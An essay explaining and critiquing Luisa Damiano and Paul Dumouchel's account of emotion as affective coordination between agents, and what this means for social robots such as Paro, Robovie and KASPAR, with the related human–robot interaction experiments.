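# Luisa Damiano's account of emotion and artificial empathy as coordination between agents

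## What question did Damiano and Dumouchel set out to answer?

Luisa Damiano is an Italian philosopher of science. She and Paul Dumouchel, a Canadian philosopher who taught at Ritsumeikan University in Kyoto, have developed an account of emotion that grew out of the study of social robots. These are physical robots built to interact with people as partners and not only as tools. One example is Paro, a furry robot seal that hospitals and nursing homes use much like a therapy dog.

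Damiano and Dumouchel hold that emotions are moments in what they call affective coordination, a process in which agents settle how they stand towards one another through gestures, postures and tones of voice that they mostly do not notice. Damiano and Dumouchel reject the ordinary, internalist view that an emotion is an event or state inside one person, which that person's face and voice may show, hide or fake. If they are right, a robot without feelings can still take a real, though limited, part in an emotional exchange.

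Damiano works in the epistemology of the sciences of the artificial, the study of what scientists can learn about life and mind by building robots, programs and synthetic cells. She is full professor of logic and philosophy of science at IULM University in Milan, and since 2007 she has worked alongside laboratory teams, including a robotics group at the University of Hertfordshire. Her main book with Dumouchel, *Living with Robots*, came out in French in 2016 and in English in 2017.

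### How the collaboration began

The project arose partly from the rules of a grant. Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas (2025), in *Conversation with Paul Dumouchel*, that Damiano was finishing her doctorate when she applied to work with him in Japan on empathy. Postdoctoral researchers there could apply for large government grants if their professor took formal responsibility, but the topic had to differ slightly from their postdoctoral one. Around 2007 Dumouchel had noticed that roboticists were building faces to mimic human emotional expressions. So he and Damiano coined the term "artificial empathy", guessing that the government would like it, and received the grant.

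The meaning of "artificial empathy" has shifted over time. In a Social Trends Institute summary of their book *Artificial Empathy*, Damiano and Dumouchel tie the term to the branch of robotics that builds machines to interact with people through emotional exchanges. In the 2025 interview, Dumouchel used it more narrowly, to mean a way of studying human–robot relations and their ethics, and denied that it names a characteristic of the robot. The broader use covers both artificial agents' capacity to interact with people through emotional signals and the research field that develops that capacity.

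An early record of what they wanted to know survives in a research diary on the website of an Italian foundation. The opening entry, Fondazione Bassetti's *Artificial Empathy* (2008), describes the robot work as an offshoot of a wider programme on whether empathy can have a naturalistic explanation, and it credits Damiano with developing the project under Dumouchel's direction. It sets out three questions:

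- Are engineers who try to generate emotion and empathy between people and machines *simulating* something or *creating* it? The entry compares this to the distance between a very sophisticated puppet and an independent agent.
- Are emotions, empathy and affection purely human characteristics that artefacts imitate, or do they appear in the interaction itself?
- At what point does imitation stop being mere imitation and become "the real thing"? Perhaps, the entry adds, the difference is one of degree.

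Damiano and Dumouchel later came to distrust the contrast between real and fake emotion, which the question of where imitation ends still depends on. They kept the idea that emotion might appear in the interaction itself.

Damiano and Dumouchel visited Japanese robotics laboratories almost every month for nearly two years. They brought a fixed list of questions, which the Fondazione Bassetti site published in September 2008. They asked roboticists what emotional effect a machine should have on people, whether an emotional relationship with it would need more than simulated behaviour, whether a human controlled it from behind the scenes, and which scientific or philosophical theories of emotion, if any, the designers relied on.

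One of Damiano and Dumouchel's first visits, described in their report on the Fondazione Bassetti site, was to ATR, a research company near Kyoto. There they met Robovie, a child-sized robot with expressive eyes. It seemed to recognise people and remember earlier meetings because each visitor wore a badge that sent it a radio signal. Damiano and Dumouchel concluded that the recognition was a property of the robot together with its altered surroundings, not of the robot alone. Robovie also depended on a remote operator for its conversation and bodily coordination with visitors. In another room they saw an android double of the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, which copied the facial movements of an operator elsewhere in the building. They first took it for a strange and faintly threatening man, and they remained uneasy after realising their mistake.

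These episodes are suggestive, but they are hard to use as evidence for a theory of human–robot emotion, because a visitor charmed by Robovie may be responding to its operator through the machine. ATR's own researcher described the android as a kind of telephone. Better cases came up in January 2009, at a workshop in Kyoto that Damiano and Dumouchel organised with Yoko Matsubara. According to the Fondazione Bassetti report, the roboticist Maja Matarić presented autonomous machines with no hidden operator, including a talking video camera on a metal cube that asked patients to re-order a pile of magazines. Patients said they enjoyed it, and often preferred it to the usual attention from nurses. Matarić argued that what a robot does affects people's willingness to engage more than how human it looks.

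Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that he was struck most on these travels by how the roboticists justified their designs. They wanted people to form some kind of emotional relationship with their machines, but they relied on psychological theories that were, in his view, "completely at odds" with what they were building. This didn't much bother them. They cited well-established theories because they felt they had to cite something, and they cared about whether the machine worked.

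This is one man's memory after some seventeen years, and he names neither the roboticists nor the theories. It does fit the 2008 questionnaire, which shows that Damiano and Dumouchel were asking about exactly this. But if the engineers cared so little about theory, their success is only weak evidence against the theories they cited, and it does not by itself establish the theory that Damiano and Dumouchel see in the engineers' practice.

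### Who contributed what

Dumouchel had set out much of the theory in a French book, *Émotions*, before Damiano reached Kyoto. The joint papers usually cite the 1999 edition, but the first edition appeared in 1995. Mark Anspach, who reviewed the book in the COV&R Bulletin (1996), found in it the claim that emotions are salient moments in a process of coordination. He also reports that the opening chapter contrasts René Descartes, for whom the passions are intimate and bodily, with Thomas Hobbes, for whom they are entirely social. For Hobbes, whether an act of vengeance comes from righteous indignation or from cruelty depends on whether the observer approves of it. Damiano translated the book into Italian in 2008.

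Damiano herself contributed more to the account of built models, which concerns what people can learn about a natural process from a robot that embodies a theory of it. She and the roboticists Lola Cañamero and Antoine Hiolle worked out criteria for judging such models in papers from 2010 and 2011. In *Towards Human–Robot Affective Co-evolution Overcoming Oppositions in Constructing Emotions and Empathy* (2015), Damiano, Dumouchel and another roboticist, Hagen Lehmann, interpret the newer work in emotional robotics as the start of a move away from treating emotions as individual states.

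In a note at the end of *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* (2018), a central paper, Damiano and Dumouchel state that they worked out its plan and contents together. Dumouchel then wrote the final text of the part on Descartes and affective coordination. Damiano wrote the introduction, the survey of social robotics and the pages on synthetic ethics, their proposal to study the ethics of social robots case by case. Because they developed the ideas jointly, it would be a mistake to credit either the theory of emotion or the work on robots to one of them alone.

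### Emotion as a private inner event

In their 2018 paper, Damiano and Dumouchel trace the internalist view to Descartes. On their reading of *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), the body produces feelings and emotions, and the mind experiences them directly. The inner emotion is therefore always genuine, because there is nothing for it to misrepresent. Outward expression is secondary, and a person can suppress it or put it on without feeling anything. It makes sense to call an emotion true or false only in its outward expression, which is true when it matches the inner state.

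On this view, any emotion a robot shows is fake because the robot has the expression without the inner state, and no experiment could change that conclusion.

Damiano and Dumouchel argue that computational cognitive science kept the structure of Descartes's picture of the mind, even though few cognitive scientists today believe in an immaterial soul. In their account, an abstract mathematical entity replaced the soul, and thinking became the computations it performs. The soul was separate from matter, and the computing mind can likewise run on any material that keeps the same functional organisation. They think this explains why people will often accept that a machine can think but deny that it can feel. Their example is the line of Sherry Turkle, a leading critic of social robots, that "simulated thinking may be thinking, but simulated feeling is never feeling".

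They start with the division between mind and body and derive others from it: production and expression, internal and external, private and social, necessary and contingent, genuine and simulated, true and false. In each pair, the first term ranks above the second.

The later pairs follow less strictly from the original one than they appear to in the list. For Descartes, emotions come from the body, the lower half of the original pair, but in the later pairs the bodily event is genuine and its expression is secondary. A theorist can also be an internalist without being a dualist. Someone who identifies fear with activity in a particular brain circuit has given up the soul but still places fear inside one individual. The genealogy shows where the habit may have come from, but not that it is wrong.

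*Emotions in Relation* (Damiano and Dumouchel, 2020) argues against internalism, the view that an emotion is located in an individual mind or body, and names two modern forms of it besides Descartes's. Martha Nussbaum treats emotions as cognitive judgements, so to be angry is, roughly, to judge that someone has done a serious wrong. Craig DeLancey treats them as affect programs, which are evolved packages of bodily and behavioural response. The two theories disagree about much, including whether an emotion is a kind of thought, but both place it inside the individual. Both can also accept that other people cause our emotions and are what our emotions are about, because internalism is only a claim about where the emotion is. When someone blushes, for example, an internalist counts the inner stirring as the emotion and the visible red face as its sign.

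On this view, according to the 2020 paper, emotions are "properties" in both senses of the word. They are features that some beings have and others lack, and they are possessions, as my anger is mine. In the later part of his conversation with Huby and Ervas, Dumouchel called the belief that emotions are private the main mistake of the psychological approach to them.

### The same split among robot builders

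Roboticists working on emotion have mostly pursued one of two aims, and Damiano and Dumouchel find the internalist picture behind both. The internal robotics of emotion, as they call it, aims to give robots emotion-like mechanisms, modelled in depth on those of humans or other animals, that should produce suitable behaviour. The external robotics of emotion, which includes Paro, omits these mechanisms and aims for a face, a body and a repertoire of movements convincing enough that people respond as if to a creature with feelings.

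They compare this with the distinction the philosopher John Searle drew in 1980 between strong and weak AI. As they present it, strong AI aims at machines that really understand and believe, while weak AI holds that machines can at best simulate human intelligence. Internal robotics applies the strong programme to emotion and aims for the genuine thing, while external robotics follows the weak one and aims only for a good imitation.

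Deep models of emotion have proved extremely hard to build, and the roboticist Domenico Parisi called the job "a task for the future" in 2014. Purely expressive robots tend to lose credibility with the people who use them. Damiano and Dumouchel's deeper objection is that both approaches look for emotion in the individual robot. The first hopes to install it there, while the second settles for its outward signs. A third line of work, the affective loop, has robot and user respond to each other's expressions in turn. It fits neither approach well, and Damiano and Dumouchel think the theories roboticists have borrowed fail to capture this practice.

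Builders of very human-like androids have also used Searle's terms. In 2007, Peter Kahn and colleagues proposed separating claims about what a humanoid robot *is* from claims about what people *perceive* it to be, with a strong and a weak version of each. Damiano and Dumouchel welcome the attention to users but think it does not go far enough. They make the same criticism of the growing practice of measuring a robot's sociability by asking people how the encounter felt. If a robot's social character exists only in the user's perception, it is still a property of one individual, the user instead of the robot. Damiano and Dumouchel want to treat social character as a distributed property, which belongs to the system that person and robot form together, as recognition did in the case of Robovie and its badges.

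### From having emotions to coordinating

Damiano and Dumouchel consider "Can machines have emotions?" a loaded question because the verb "have" implies the internalist view. They concede that the answer in that sense is probably no, and Dumouchel said flatly in 2025 that robots do not have emotions. They do not claim to have discovered feelings in machines.

Damiano and Dumouchel propose a different question, "Can robots affectively coordinate with humans?" They are asking whether a robot and a person can influence each other through their expressions, so that each helps determine how the other is disposed to act. They answer yes, within narrow limits, and Damiano was still defending the approach three years later in *Emotions in (Human-Robot) Relation* (2023).

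They claim that the new question's main advantage is that researchers can test it. An experimenter can investigate whether a particular robot and person coordinate meaningfully by varying what the robot expresses and watching what the person then does, and the reverse. Whether a machine has an inner life is a metaphysical problem, with no agreed way to settle it from outside. In a footnote they say, more carefully, that nobody has to resolve the question of coordination in theory before studying it in the laboratory. This question also has no general answer, so researchers must ask it again for each machine and each setting. A good result with Paro in a nursing home would not answer it for a robot that trains stroke patients. In *Artificial Empathy*, a call for papers for a journal issue on the subject, Damiano, Dumouchel and Lehmann gave the field's fundamental question the same conditional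 form, asking under which conditions a robot can become a social partner.

An internalist can accept every result such experiments might produce. Suppose the person and the robot do adjust to each other, turn by turn, and the person ends up calmer, fonder and more willing to continue. The internalist will say that a machine without emotions has affected a human being who has them. Experiments can show that coordination occurs, but not that emotion consists in coordination. If it doesn't, "affective" describes only the human half of the exchange. The change of question makes part of the problem testable, but the rest still depends on a theory of what emotions are.

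## What is an emotion, if it is not a private inner state?

Damiano and Dumouchel argue in their 2020 paper that because human beings gain and lose mainly through their dealings with one another, a person's material situation does not determine their interests. People's preferences depend partly on one another's. People need to resolve the uncertainty about how they are disposed towards each other, and on this account they do so through affective coordination. Through it, they jointly determine what they intend to do and what they intend towards each other.

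Damiano and Dumouchel contrast this with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. Its models of coordination start with players whose interests already overlap and describe how those players can match their actions. Damiano and Dumouchel think these models leave out a question that matters a great deal in life: "who do you want to play with?"

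### A game and what comes before it

This example is not theirs, but it illustrates the difference. Ana and Ben are neighbours who could clear an overgrown path on Saturday, a job that takes two people. Each can come or stay at home. The numbers give the value of each outcome to Ana, then to Ben.

| | Ben comes | Ben stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana comes** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Ana stays at home** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

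Both coming and both staying at home are stable outcomes, because in either case neither gains by switching alone. Ana does better by coming if she thinks the chance that Ben will come is above one half, since 4 times that chance is then more than 2. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other will.

So far, the value of working together has been fixed at 4. Suppose the path and the tools stay the same, but Ana and Ben can't stand each other, which lowers that value by 3 for each of them. Working together is now worth 1, less than the 2 they get from staying at home, so both stay at home whatever they expect the other to do. If they instead enjoy each other's company and that adds 1, working together is worth 5, and Ana should come if the chance that Ben will come is above two in five.

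We still need to explain what determines the penalty of 3 or the bonus of 1. Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that whether he likes someone depends, especially at the beginning, on whether that person likes him. The same holds for the other person, so he called the matter "undecidable". In the example, if Ana's feeling about Ben's company always equals his about hers, a penalty of 3 for both fits the rule, but so does a bonus of 1 for both, or any other matching pair. Their actual exchange of looks and tones of voice has to determine which pair they reach. Their feelings need not end up equal, because each attitude only partly determines the other, and Dumouchel allows that one person may like another who does not like them back.

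An economist may reply that the example just writes affect into the payoffs, so ordinary game theory can handle it. Game theory can model the result and, to some extent, the process that leads to it. In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) had already treated the choice between possible games as a larger coordination game with several stable outcomes. They call the problem players face in this larger game "game determination". The complaint that game theorists never ask whom to play with therefore applies only to the standard models.

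Ross and Dumouchel were responding to the economist Robert Frank, who argued that emotions evolved to stop people from going back on their threats and promises. Frank thought this worked reliably enough to sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Ross and Dumouchel reject this on mathematical grounds. They agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore that no consistent account is possible of games in which players hold back from their own best move, as Frank's theory requires. They conclude that emotions can still commit people in assurance games, where a convincing sign that one player will cooperate gives the other a reason to cooperate too.

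### Expression before emotion

In the 2004 paper, emotions are social signals, coded in conventions that evolved with a culture. In the 2020 paper, the signals are affective expressions, and emotions arise from exchanging them. People usually notice others' expressions slightly more than their own.

Damiano and Dumouchel argue that nobody could carry out the whole process on purpose. If Ana had to intend to become friendly towards Ben before she could become friendly, that intention would already be an attitude towards him, and something would have had to produce it. If another intention produced it, that one would need an explanation too, and so on without end. So some attitudes must form without anyone intending them. The argument works, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. People do set out to charm, placate or intimidate each other, and the regress does not rule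 out deliberate steps within a process that began unintentionally.

Coordination between agents is continuous, and most of it goes unnamed. An emotion is a moment that stands out. The agents' attitudes may reach a fixed point, where each person's expression keeps confirming the other's, as in a settled affection. Their attitudes may suddenly reverse, as when a friendly dinner turns into a quarrel. Or one person may remain unable to work out what the other intends. Damiano and Dumouchel say each of these moments is an emotion because of some aspect of the coordination between at least two agents, not because of anyone's mental or bodily state.

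If an emotion is a moment that stands out in an exchange of expressions, the exchange must already be under way when the emotion occurs. An internalist would say instead that fear comes first and the face shows it. According to Anspach's review in the COV&R-Bulletin, Dumouchel argued in his 1995 book that a person may feel something intensely, but whether it is fear or remorse depends on the history and present course of that person's relations with others, not on the inner sensation. The expression reveals a readiness to act in some way, and the other person's response establishes after the fact what the emotion was.

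Sincerity also needs a new definition, because there is no longer an inner state for a smile to match. Damiano and Dumouchel propose that "sincerity is consistency", a phrase they credit to the 2004 paper. They explain it with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's idea of a projectible predicate, a description that people can safely carry over from past cases to new ones. For example, "green" is projectible, and after seeing many green emeralds we expect the next one to be green. So Ben's forgiveness of Ana is sincere if "reconciled" remains a good description of how they treat each other. If he is cold to her next week and works against her the week after, his forgiveness was not sincere.

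### Empathy without mind-reading

Most theorists treat empathy as a way of finding out what is going on in someone else. Schmetkamp (2020) says it leads first of all to a grasp of another's emotions or beliefs, while the empathiser still distinguishes self from other. Some theorists think people infer emotions from behaviour using a rough theory of how minds work, while others think people simulate the other's state in themselves.

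Damiano and Dumouchel reject both, along with the assumption that responding to someone's emotion has to start with recognising it. They wrote in 2018 that agents in an interaction directly determine each other's emotional state. Their best-known example comes from *Living with Robots*, and Craig DeLancey quotes it in his review of the book (2018). A person can meet another's anger with fear, shame, anger or even laughter, and none of these responses is wrong in advance. There would be one right answer if the task were to identify the anger, but each response instead changes the exchange in a different way, and laughter may end the anger or make it much worse. The review in The Philosophers' Magazine applies the idea to fear, which other people can mirror, soothe or find amusing.

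Empathy is then a way of taking part in coordination, in which a person is moved by someone's expression and moves them in turn. Dumouchel even told Huby and Ervas that empathy, as people commonly think of it, does not exist. A parent who feels for a hurt child, for example, will likely also be angry with whoever hurt the child. Dumouchel argues that the sympathy is tied to the anger, and that psychologists are wrong to treat sympathy as a separate state that makes people kinder in general.

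DeLancey, whose own theory of affect programs is internalist, thinks the anger example is misleading. If Tom is angry and Steve is afraid, Steve is afraid because he has registered Tom's anger. Steve's fear can rest on a mistake, even though fear is neither true nor false, and we need to know whether Tom was angry to judge whether Steve had good reason to be afraid. Steve can register the anger quickly and unconsciously. Psychologists who place emotions inside individuals have long studied fast, unconscious reactions, so the speed of affective exchange is not evidence against recognition.

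This seems right. The four responses show that recognising anger does not dictate what to do about it, which few people would dispute, but all four are responses to anger. Damiano and Dumouchel could answer that Steve picks up only an expression, whose meaning stays open until he reacts. That answer fits a man shouting with a raised fist much less well than it fits vague cases such as being "upset", which Dumouchel noted in 2025 covers anything from anger to sadness.

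### A mind made of relations

This theory of emotion is part of a larger claim about minds. In *Living with Robots*, Damiano and Dumouchel place the mind "in the relations that obtain between epistemic agents" (agents capable of knowing things) rather than in the brain or the head. DeLancey calls this a version of Francisco Varela's radical embodiment. Varela, a Chilean biologist, held that cognition arises from a living body's engagement with its surroundings.

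*Living with Robots* rests part of its case on a reading of Descartes. It argues that he could doubt everything outside his own mind only by thinking of himself as functioning in an environment, even if that environment contained nothing but a deceiving demon. Richard Baron, reviewing the book for *Philosophy Now* in 2019, calls this a dubious use of Descartes, because the thought experiment needs only the possibility of an environment. A merely possible demon gives no reason to think that the mind extends beyond the thinker.

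The Philosophers' Magazine review is more favorable to Damiano and Dumouchel's reading of Descartes, but it focuses on a different argument. Descartes held that animals have no minds, yet on this reading they still have a mechanical kind of cognition, which humans share and add thought to. This may help explain how people and robots could deal with each other without being alike, but it does not help show that the mind lies in relations. The reviewer notes that it also revives the old problem of how a person's mechanical and nonmaterial parts interact.

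Baron has a more general objection that does not depend on Descartes. Robot builders may have to think about a network of people and machines, but that network could still arise from separate beings that think and feel. Neuroscientists have learned much about social life by studying neurons, which are inside individual skulls. DeLancey's example is mental rotation, the ability to turn an object in the imagination. It helps an organism move in a world of solid objects, and nobody could explain it without mentioning that world, yet the organism does the rotating with its own internal representations. Emotions could likewise exist largely for dealing with others and still be events inside one animal.

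### Terror at a flood

People also have emotions when nobody else is there. DeLancey lists being terrified by a flood, delighted by a shiny rock on the beach and sad that a beloved tree has fallen, and complains that *Living with Robots* never discusses such cases. Dumouchel had discussed them in a 1995 book. According to the COV&R-Bulletin review, he accepted that a broken Coke machine can set off an emotion as easily as a person can. He held that emotions are social because people express them in ways that others are sensitive to. The book ends with the pleasure of listening to music alone in one's room. The 2020 paper gives a shorter version of this reply, which is that an emotion need not have another person as its cause or target.

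DeLancey's cases raise a further problem, because a person delighted on an empty beach has no one to coordinate with. Damiano and Dumouchel could say that the coordination need not be happening at the time. A ten-euro note locked in a drawer is still money because of what people do with such notes elsewhere, and delight on an empty beach might be delight because of the person's history of dealings with others. This position is respectable and fits the 1995 remarks on fear and remorse, but it is weaker than the claim that an emotion is a moment in a process between two agents. It also has trouble accounting for fear in animals that live alone and for the emotional states of the people Baron mentions who grow up without social contact.

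DeLancey goes further and argues that inner emotions make coordination possible. Suppose Tom and Steve are each alone, watched by someone they can't see. The observer sees that Tom is angry and Steve is happy, and uses this to decide how to deal with each. If emotions existed only between agents, neither man would yet have one. Damiano and Dumouchel could say that the observer is reading dispositions that have not yet become emotions. But Tom would have his disposition by himself, before any exchange, and others could use it to predict how he will act, which makes it very close to what internalists mean by anger.

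The other reply in the 2020 paper is to stop relying on the everyday word "emotion". Damiano and Dumouchel accept that their definition excludes some things that people call emotions and includes others that people don't, and they consider this a strength. They point out that untrained intuition is a poor guide to physics, and that theorists who relied on the everyday word have been unable to agree even on a list of basic emotions.

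Scientists do redefine words, and biologists were right to stop calling whales fish, but they still had to explain the animals they had reclassified. If terror at a flood is not an emotion, it is still a state with a pounding heart and a strong urge to run, much like terror at an attacker. A theory of coordination between agents does not explain that state, so for such cases the redefinition replaces the original question instead of answering it. The redefinition would be easier to accept if Damiano and Dumouchel said which solitary states still count as emotions, or what it allows researchers to predict that the old definition did not.

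Damiano and Dumouchel's comparison with height has a similar weakness. They say that sadness belongs to an individual who could not have it independently of others, just as John is taller than Louise but could not be taller all by himself. The comparison does show that a property of one person can require a second. But if John is taller because he is 180 centimetres tall and Louise is 165, he would still be 180 centimetres tall if he were alone. An internalist could accept sadness on that model, with each person bringing a private quantity to the comparison. A tug of war would have been a better example, since the tension in the rope lasts only while both teams pull. The grammar also differs, since "John is sad" is complete without a second person to compare him with, unlike "John is taller".

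### Feigned feeling

*Living with Robots* asks why the internal side of an emotion should be true and the external side false, and adds that nobody seems ever to have posed the question. DeLancey finds this astonishing. He points out that literature is full of smiling villains, everyone has faked a feeling, and some people do it for a living. He says we know that an emotion is feigned because the display does not match what the person feels, or how that person usually acts when expressing emotions honestly.

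The second half of that test comes close to equating sincerity with consistency, and it may be the half that matters in practice. A swindler who courts a rich widow for her money will usually give himself away eventually, but he could also play the devoted husband for thirty years and die undiscovered, having felt nothing throughout. Most people would call him insincere despite his consistent conduct, and presumably he would too. Later conduct is worth attending to because it is often the best evidence of sincerity that other people will get, but here it misleads them about a separate fact, which is what the husband felt.

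### What mirror neurons can support

Damiano and Dumouchel look to mirror neurons for biological support. Neuroscientists discovered these cells in rhesus monkeys in the early 1990s (*What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?*, 2025). The cells fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform a similar one. In 2018 Damiano and Dumouchel suggested that such mechanisms also link seeing an emotional expression with producing one. If so, people could affect each other's emotions without first working out what the other feels.

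*A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (2025) reviews brain-imaging studies in which experiencing pain, disgust or touch activated some of the same networks as watching someone else experience it. The function of this overlap is less clear. In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (2021), Heyes and Catmur concluded that mirror-neuron areas help with low-level tasks, such as telling one type of grip from another, but not with inferring what someone intends. This is compatible with Damiano and Dumouchel's view, since they do not think affective exchange depends on such inferences. But a role in distinguishing grips does not show that these areas help two people settle whether they want anything to do with each other.

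The link between mirror responses and felt empathy is also loose. In a brain-imaging experiment described in *The body in language, the language beyond the body*, people carried out hand and mouth actions and listened to the sounds of such actions. Those with stronger mirror responses scored higher on an empathy questionnaire. Differences in brain activity explained about 40% of the variation in scores, which is a lot for a questionnaire but leaves more than half unexplained. In *Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy responses*, 54 people showed similar patterns of activity for their own pain and a stranger's, but the lonelier ones felt less empathic. Even on the narrower subject of pain, Cascella, Manchiaro and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror Neurons and Pain*, describe a literature of mixed concepts and methods.

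Internalists can use the same findings. *Oxytocin modulation of the insular cortex* sets out a hypothesis in which an observer's brain maps signs of another person's distress onto its representation of the observer's own body, and so simulates the other's state. Damiano and Dumouchel want to do without this inner simulation. DeLancey adds that to say the same neurons fire in both people, a researcher must already have identified an emotion in the person being watched, so the evidence describes one person who has an emotion and another who recognises it and reacts. To support affective coordination in particular, experimenters would have to follow both people over time and show that each one's expression changes the other's disposition. Scanning one person who watches a stranger in pain cannot show this, because the stranger has no chance to respond.

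## How can a robot take part in an emotional exchange without feelings of its own?

In an affective loop, a robot senses a person's expression through a camera, a microphone or touch sensors, and responds with its own. The person reacts, and the cycle repeats. Damiano and Dumouchel quote Kristina Höök, who wrote that the user should "step-by-step feel more and more involved with the system". They also borrow the phrase "intelligent expression" from Ana Paiva and colleagues to describe displays that keep adjusting to the user's expressions.

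The most advanced robots choose their expressions using components that recognise the user's emotion and generate one for the robot. Engineers model these components only loosely on animals or people, and sometimes invent them without any such model. Damiano and Dumouchel don't consider this a defect. They think a robot doesn't need an inner life if it can coordinate with its partner and surroundings during the exchange, because human emotional life depends on the same ability.

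*Closing the Affective Loop* (Pang, Kennington and Kawahara, 2026) describes a recent version that runs on a robot called Misty II. The software uses a lexicon of more than 20,000 English words to score what a person says for pleasantness, arousal and dominance, and a second program estimates emotion from the person's face. A small language model receives the words and the scores, writes a reply of at most fifteen words and predicts an emotion label. Another program uses the label to generate the robot's movements. The system then scores the robot's own words and movements and feeds the result into the next turn.

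The "affective state" of this robot is therefore only a record of what it has expressed. An internalist would not accept this record as a feeling, but it happens to fit Damiano and Dumouchel's claim that expression comes before emotion.

### Where the emotion is located

Damiano and Dumouchel call the emotion in such a loop distributed. Suppose a man grumbles to a robot about his day, the robot lowers its head, and he laughs and starts to tell the story as a joke. The change of mood depended on what both of them did. The designers could not have built it into the robot beforehand, and the man did not simply imagine it.

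Raya Jones came close to this position in 2017. Jones called the growing practice of rating robots by their users' impressions a "relational turn", because it suggested that sociability arises in the interaction. Damiano and Dumouchel consider this turn only a first step, because such ratings still place sociability in the user alone.

In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025), Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues report an experiment at the University of Turin in which 42 students talked for 15 to 20 minutes with NAO, a small humanoid robot, about studying, coffee and sleep. For one group, the robot chose each line from eight emotional versions to suit the emotion that software had detected in the student's last answer, and its eyes changed colour to match. The other group heard neutral lines from the robot with its eye lights off. The researchers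 discarded interviews in which the equipment failed or the robot misread too many emotions, which left 19 students in the first group and 15 in the second.

Students who talked to the adaptive robot rated its emotional responsiveness higher than students who talked to the neutral one (29.1 against 22.3), and they attributed more of a mind to it. But three people who rated the students' answers found no overall difference in how emotional or personal the answers were. Buracchio and colleagues report more emotional answers from the adaptive group at two of the twelve turns, but the neutral group's averages there, 0.5 and 0.8, are below the lowest score the scale allows, so that result is hard to trust.

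This robot would count as a success if judged only by its users' reports, but there was very little mutual influence, even in conversations selected because the robot had read the student well. Damiano and Dumouchel are right that users can respond well to a robot without much mutual influence, so they can't use people's warm reports about robots as evidence of affective coordination.

### Two tests for a built model

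Damiano's work on built models gives the claim a more exact form. Researchers who build a system to test a theory call this the synthetic method; biologists, for example, build synthetic cells to test theories of how the first living cells formed. Damiano and Dumouchel judge such models by the two criteria from her papers with Cañamero and Hiolle:

- A model has *phenomenological relevance* if it reproduces the behaviour of its target, by whatever means.
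- A model has *organisational relevance* if it reproduces the mechanism behind that behaviour, as some scientific theory describes it.

Either kind of relevance can also be "progressive" or "interactive". It is progressive when the model does something unexpected that bears on the natural process, and interactive when the model can draw natural systems, such as people, into exchanges that help researchers study the process.

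Searle's weak AI aims only for phenomenological relevance, while strong AI aims for full organisational relevance and expects the right behaviour to follow. Damiano and Dumouchel think these two categories leave out too many cases. For example, a model could reproduce its target's organisation and still behave in new ways, which would make it a new variety of the target rather than a copy.

The result of both tests depends on what the model is supposed to be a model of. Paro, the robot seal, comes out differently under the two theories of emotion:

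| | Emotion as an inner state | Emotion as affective coordination |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | The emotional process inside one animal or person | The exchange between two agents |
| **Phenomenological relevance** | Limited but interactive: Paro shows some emotional behaviour, and people respond to it | Partial: Paro and a person produce some of the behaviour of such an exchange |
| **Organisational relevance** | Little or none: Paro has no animal-like emotional mechanism | Partial: expressions on each side alter what the other is disposed to do |
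| **Verdict** | An imitation, useful for studying people | A limited partner of a new kind |

Damiano and Dumouchel name Paro only when they apply the internalist view. Their more favourable verdict is about "many" current social robots, so the right-hand column rests on the assumption that Paro is one of them.

Damiano and Dumouchel say openly that the assessment of Paro, the robot seal, varies with the concept of emotion. Nobody has found a new mechanism inside it. Evidence still matters, since a particular robot might fail to engage anyone. But the organisational test, which was meant to separate how a system works from what it does, has become much easier to pass. If the mechanism of emotion is an exchange of expressions, an experimenter who has observed the exchange has also observed the mechanism. An internalist could fairly complain that Damiano and Dumouchel redefined the mechanism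 as an exchange Paro already took part in.

Damiano and Dumouchel cite work suggesting that robots engage people's affections, including a study by Peter Kahn and colleagues of how owners of AIBO, a robot dog, wrote about their pets in online forums. They cite no experiment for their larger claim that robots and people draw each other into cycles of expression that change what both are disposed to do.

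### Does the robot change too?

Affective coordination is mutual by definition, so the robot's dispositions should change as well as the person's. But Damiano and Dumouchel say only that these exchanges change the dispositions of users "and sometimes also" those of the robots, and they add in a footnote that this depends on the machine. When only the person changes, the robot's part is closer to that of a sad song, which can alter a listener's mood but does not respond to the listener.

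Damiano and Dumouchel's two favourite examples have opposite weaknesses. Paro works entirely on its own, but Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that it is nearly "a glorified teddy bear". A dog will chase a stick or watch a fly, so its owner shares a world with it, whereas Paro doesn't engage with anything beyond the person holding it. Dumouchel called this a relation of "pure sociality" and did not think it healthy. He would prefer robots to have an aim of their own that a person can share.

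KASPAR, a humanoid robot that therapists use to train autistic children in social skills, does have such aims. Damiano and Dumouchel say that its range of affective coordination "can be quite large". They also call it semi-autonomous. Dumouchel explained in 2025 that a computer or a person outside this type of robot tells it, for example, to turn left or to speak. He did not say how much of KASPAR's behavior each controls. Whenever a therapist picks the robot's next gesture after watching the child's face, the robot's response depends on a person with ordinary feelings. Damiano and Dumouchel could include the therapist in the system, as they included the visitors' badges in Robovie's, but then KASPAR's wide range would not be evidence of what a robot can do without feelings.

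Experiments have so far shown the human half of the exchange more clearly than the robot's. For *Multivariate Timing and Granger Causality Analysis of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry* (Hsu, Kelbakh and colleagues, 2026), 26 adults in Kyoto watched Nikola, an android with a child's face, smile and frown over a live video link. The participants' lips and jaws began to match the android's after about 200 milliseconds, and their brows and the corners of their mouths after about 400. Nikola's movements also helped predict a person's next facial movements, beyond what that person's earlier movements could predict. But the experimenters had set Nikola's movements in advance, so the participants could not affect them.

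People may respond more to a robot that responds to them. In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), people's faces showed more engagement when the robot gave small listening signals that fitted the sentiment of what they were saying. The median score was about 44, compared with 17 for a robot that gave none. This contrasts with the Turin result, perhaps because people's faces react more readily than their way of talking changes. Facial expressions are also closer to what Damiano and Dumouchel mean by affective expression, which people mostly don't attend to.

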